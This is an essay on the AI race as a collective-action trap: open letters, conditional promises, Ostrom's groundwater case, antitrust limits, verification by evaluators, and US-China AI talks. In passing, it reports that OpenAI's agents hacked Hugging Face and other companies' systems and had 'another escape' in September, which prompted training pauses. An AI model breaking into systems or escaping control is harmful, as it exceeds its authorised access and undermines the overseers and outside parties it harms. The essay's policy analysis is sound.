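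Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to create common knowledge with an open letter in February 2026, when the US Department of War was pressing AI companies to drop some of their limits on military use. In the letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of making each company afraid that its rivals would yield, and wrote that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

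A public statement can also be insincere. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some stag hunts, a player wants the other to cooperate even if it doesn't plan to cooperate itself. In the stag hunt between two governments described earlier, a government that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races too. It would therefore promise to hold back whether or not it meant to, so the promise isn't evidence of its intentions unless the government backs it with an inspection or a sacrifice.

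A company that makes a conditional promise, such as "we will slow down if you do", risks little, because it doesn't have to act until the others have committed. If the race is a collective-action trap, companies also have a selfish reason to want regulation that binds both them and their rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discuss regulation alongside voluntary cooperation.

### When a model becomes an excuse

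The political scientist Elinor Ostrom warned about this way of thinking in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of fisheries, pastures and water supplies that people could ruin by overusing them. Other scholars had modeled these cases as prisoner's dilemmas and concluded that only state control or private ownership could save them. Their models held some things constant, such as whether the players can talk and what happens to those who cheat. Ostrom objected that policymakers then took these constraints "on faith as being fixed in empirical settings". Unlike the prisoners, whom the police keep apart, fishermen can meet and try to change their situation.

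Elinor Ostrom found many groups that had changed their own rules, including one in what amounted to a pumping race. By the 1940s, cities and companies near Los Angeles were taking so much water from the West Basin, an underground water supply, that seawater was seeping in. A city that cut back alone would only have left more for the others. Some users sued and used the case to find out how much everyone was pumping and to negotiate. They drafted an agreement to pump less that would take effect only when the users of about 80% of the water had signed. The court later approved a settlement, and an official called a watermaster reported each year how much each party pumped.

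The groundwater users of West Basin knew they were in a collective-action trap. Knowing this helped because they went on to write a conditional promise, with a court to enforce it and someone to check the pumps.

The 80% threshold also made agreement easier. If five AI companies are each independently 90% likely to be willing to slow down, a plan that needs all five has a 59% chance of going ahead, while a plan that needs any four has a 92% chance. The drawback is that one company might stay out. A holdout in West Basin could take some extra water, but an AI company that kept going while four others slowed down might gain a decisive strategic advantage, if such a thing is possible.

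Ostrom limited her cases to groups of 50 to 15,000 people within a single country, and she left out groups that could seriously harm outsiders or form a cartel. Frontier firms could do both. Her work is therefore good evidence that a trap need not be permanent, but much weaker evidence that AI companies will get out of this one by themselves.

Her warning applies to them more directly. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it could not commit to unilaterally following its own recommendations for the industry. It was treating its rivals' behavior as fixed, although they base their decisions partly on what Anthropic does. If every company reasons this way, none of them slows down, and all of them can use the same diagnosis as an excuse.

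Amodei's change of position shows that a constraint can be less fixed than it seems. In January he called even slowing AI substantially untenable, but by September he was arguing that companies had to do it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. These are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't remove the obstacles he had named in January, that authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could enforce an agreement. The break-in may have made other companies more willing to listen, but Amodei also seems to have decided that a slowdown was worth attempting despite the difficulty.

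### Requests, promises and actions

Anthropic in June and "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28 both asked for something that did not yet exist. Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable way to pause. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They asked for the ability to slow down, which governments would use, as Nolan put it, "if it ever becomes necessary", and signing did not require them to change anything immediately.

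The letter's breadth was new. Its signers came from the largest companies and from smaller labs such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers by August 2, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company. Mowshowitz noted the day after the letter appeared that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. An executive at either company could no longer assume that the other's leaders were unconcerned.

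Amodei's essay of September 12 proposed three steps. First, frontier firms would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but left slowing AI to the later two steps, which require others to agree.

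Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favorably. They gave up nothing by approving, but doing so made it harder for either to say later that he would slow down if only his rivals were interested.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps toward voluntarily following the rest of the framework. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

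On November 22 Pachocki suggested using perplexity to measure the pace. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could monitor its AI's behavior well enough.

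Eight days later Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

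In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also explained that loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could game it. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because o1 improved so much in later training. Companies that could not go below a certain loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

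| Date in 2026 | Request | Promise | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4, Anthropic | A coordinated, verifiable way to pause | | |
| July 28, employees | Government support for tools to control the pace | | |
| September 12, Amodei | Industry-wide and global coordination | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Evaluators had begun work by November |
| November 22, Pachocki | Common limits based partly on loss | | Published OpenAI's loss figures |
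| November 30, Altman and Brockman | Shared limits on superintelligence | Never to build it in a way that surrenders human control | |
| December 4, Kaplan | Better shared measures | | Published Anthropic's loss curve |

The actions in the table all give outsiders more information. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). So publishing them was a small costly signal of the kind Imbrie, Daniels and Toner had recommended. Within two weeks Kaplan had answered it "in kind". Two close rivals had each given something up after the other moved, which is how conditional cooperation usually starts. But publishing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying for six months, and neither company has shown that it would match the other's delay as readily.

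### Objections to pacing

The most common objection is that China would not wait. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the US government could pause AI even if it seemed to be getting out of control. He worried that China would continue and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

Amodei answers that American companies can slow down without losing the country's lead, provided that the United States keeps its export controls. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically powerful, but Chinese models may be only nine months behind. If they are, and American labs delayed by a year while Chinese labs continued at the same speed, China would reach that point three months before the United States. His plan therefore needs either Chinese cooperation or a wider gap. As Arbel and Tokson argue,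 Chinese labs learn from American releases, so an American slowdown might also slow them, though nobody knows by how much.

Sinofsky's objection, that the companies could just stop, is strongest against executives who signed the letter, such as Amodei and Pachocki, because they have far more influence over the pace of AI development than most of the 1,324 signatories. They can reply that stopping alone might only change who leads, and that an agreement would do more. This is a fair reply to the demand that one company stop, but it does not excuse a company from making a conditional offer. Anthropic or OpenAI could propose a specific delay, say which rivals would have to match it, and choose an outsider to judge whether they had. If the rivals refused, the company would have lost little, and everyone would know which rivals had refused.

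Karpf objects that the leading companies would gain. He thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and he points out that it was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market while its chief executive proposed rules for everyone. A limit on the frontier could preserve the companies' ranking at the time it took effect. There is a precedent in the car industry, where in 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading carmakers of using an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls as a way to delay installing them. They settled without admitting guilt.

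A limit on the most capable models would tend to reduce Anthropic's lead, because it would restrict the leading companies first while smaller ones could keep improving until they reached the limit. Expensive audits would tend to increase that lead if they applied to small companies too. Karpf does not deny that competition is dangerous, and he agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but he objects to the industry policing itself. The July letter and Amodei's legislative proposals partly meet this objection because both ask for government involvement, though a company that drafts the rules can still favor itself.

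Others find the language too soft. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants an international ban on superintelligence, argued more generally in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so plainly. He thinks officials are less likely to take a warning seriously if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. By that standard, "Pacing the Frontier" was timid. It said AI could create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed".

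The mild wording probably attracted many of the signatures. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% could sign, and so could someone who put it at 50% or an executive with products to sell. But the wording also let them sign without settling what they had agreed to. For the signers, pacing meant having the tools to slow down. Amodei wants to slow down now, though he says pacing does not mean halting training. Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable AI becomes. Companies can't keep a promise to one another if they disagree about what it means.

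### Washington and Beijing

President Trump's main response was the voluntary accord that Zuckerberg had drafted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", and David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

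The accord offers some support for Amodei's belief in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pressures others to match it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Six companies endorsed outside evaluators 17 days after he promised that Anthropic would use them. But the accord includes no penalties and no request that anyone slow down. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced many new products, including a personal assistant. The New York Times also reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems.

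The administration has been more willing to talk to China than to restrain American companies. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calling it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is probably harmless because it comes from Trump's renaming of the whole technology, but officials will still have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

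Under the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on November 10, the United States and China would share methods for testing models before release and for keeping them under human control, and would warn each other of serious incidents. He said this would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same article. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

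At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

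These talks address accidents and misunderstandings, and they suit a security dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma. If an American AI agent attacks a Chinese power station by mistake, a quick warning could prevent retaliation, but it would not make either country build AI more slowly. The channel for such warnings is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were also straining relations.

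Still, the talks weaken the claim that China would never discuss AI safety. Xi has publicly asked for more coordination than Trump has offered. He may be sincere, or he may want to slow a country that is ahead. An American proposal for matching, verifiable limits would be an easy way to find out.

### What companies may legally agree to

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The main obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel.

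Good intentions are not a reliable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down might have to make much the same argument.

Even a conditional promise could cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors that it would end a price war if its only rival did too. The commission called this an invitation to collude. Courts might be more lenient toward a proposal about safety than one about prices, but a company's lawyers would not want to take that risk.

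Companies have much more freedom to ask the government for a rule. Under a doctrine that began with a 1961 Supreme Court case about railroads, competitors may lobby together even for laws that would restrict competition. A joint letter to Washington is therefore a safer first step than a private agreement, and this partly answers the charge that the signers were only passing responsibility to someone else. Companies may also slow down independently. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each lab would adopt common limits on its own, which may be easier to defend than a contract between labs.

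Congress could remove most of the antitrust obstacle by requiring limits or by exempting safety agreements that an official supervises. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, so an administration that wanted a coordinated slowdown could start there. Antitrust law explains why companies have not signed a deal among themselves, but not why they have done so little individually.

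### What outsiders can check

An agreement also needs someone to check that the parties are keeping it. In Armstrong's two-team example, a penalty above 0.3 times the value of winning was enough to stop the rival from cutting its precautions, if cheating was always caught. The penalty would have to exceed 0.6 times that value if inspectors caught cheating half the time, and three times that value if they caught it one time in ten. Few governments could impose a penalty that large on a company, and none could impose it on China.

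Embedded evaluators could make cheating much easier to detect inside American companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave an early indication of how this might work when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers.

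Anthropic's reason is sensible, since publishing a recipe for faster research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But without publication, rivals have to trust METR instead of checking the evidence themselves. OpenAI might accept METR's word, particularly if METR had similar access there. Beijing would have much less reason to trust an American organization.

The loss figures also don't show which company is ahead, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own private code, and harder code gives a higher loss. An outside evaluator could make the scores comparable by testing both companies' models on the same secret text, but this would still miss gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's two November essays proposed no outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan's post did. Companies could easily announce a limit that each one measures for itself, but others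 would find it hard to trust.

### Signs that naming the trap had helped

Companies have slowed some work since July, but the timing suggests that accidents influenced them more than letters did. OpenAI stopped training after its agents broke into other companies' systems, and again after another escape in September. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted by The Rupture Brief. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, and the pause was not part of an agreement with a rival.

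In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the companies' announcements. Customers therefore saw no obvious slowdown in the months when executives of both companies were asking for one. The calls for pacing may still have had some effect, because the models might have come out even sooner without them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a better way to find out whether naming the trap helps companies coordinate. It reports how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to change if companies coordinated the pace of development. The current figures are therefore a useful baseline, but they also suggest that Anthropic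 has not yet changed its own work as much as it thinks the industry should.

The best evidence that naming the trap had helped would be a company delaying a model that it could safely have sold, with no recent accident to explain the decision, because a rival had agreed to do the same. Several other events would also count:

- A second company gives outside evaluators the access that Anthropic promised, and they report a violation that the company would have preferred to hide.
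- OpenAI and Anthropic let the same evaluator measure their models, then stop at a limit that one of them has reached and the other has not.
- Congress passes a law that limits the pace, or protects supervised agreements from antitrust claims, and companies that signed the July letter support it when it would delay their own products.
- The US and Chinese governments use their incident channel for a real warning, and go on to exchange inspections or limits.

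The hopeful view would be less plausible if a generous offer got no response, or if a company weakened a safety policy because its rivals had not signed anything. Some of the July signers can supply evidence themselves. If pacing tools become available and their employers decline to use them, these signers can say so publicly or refuse to work on the next model, and their employers could no longer blame the lack of tools.
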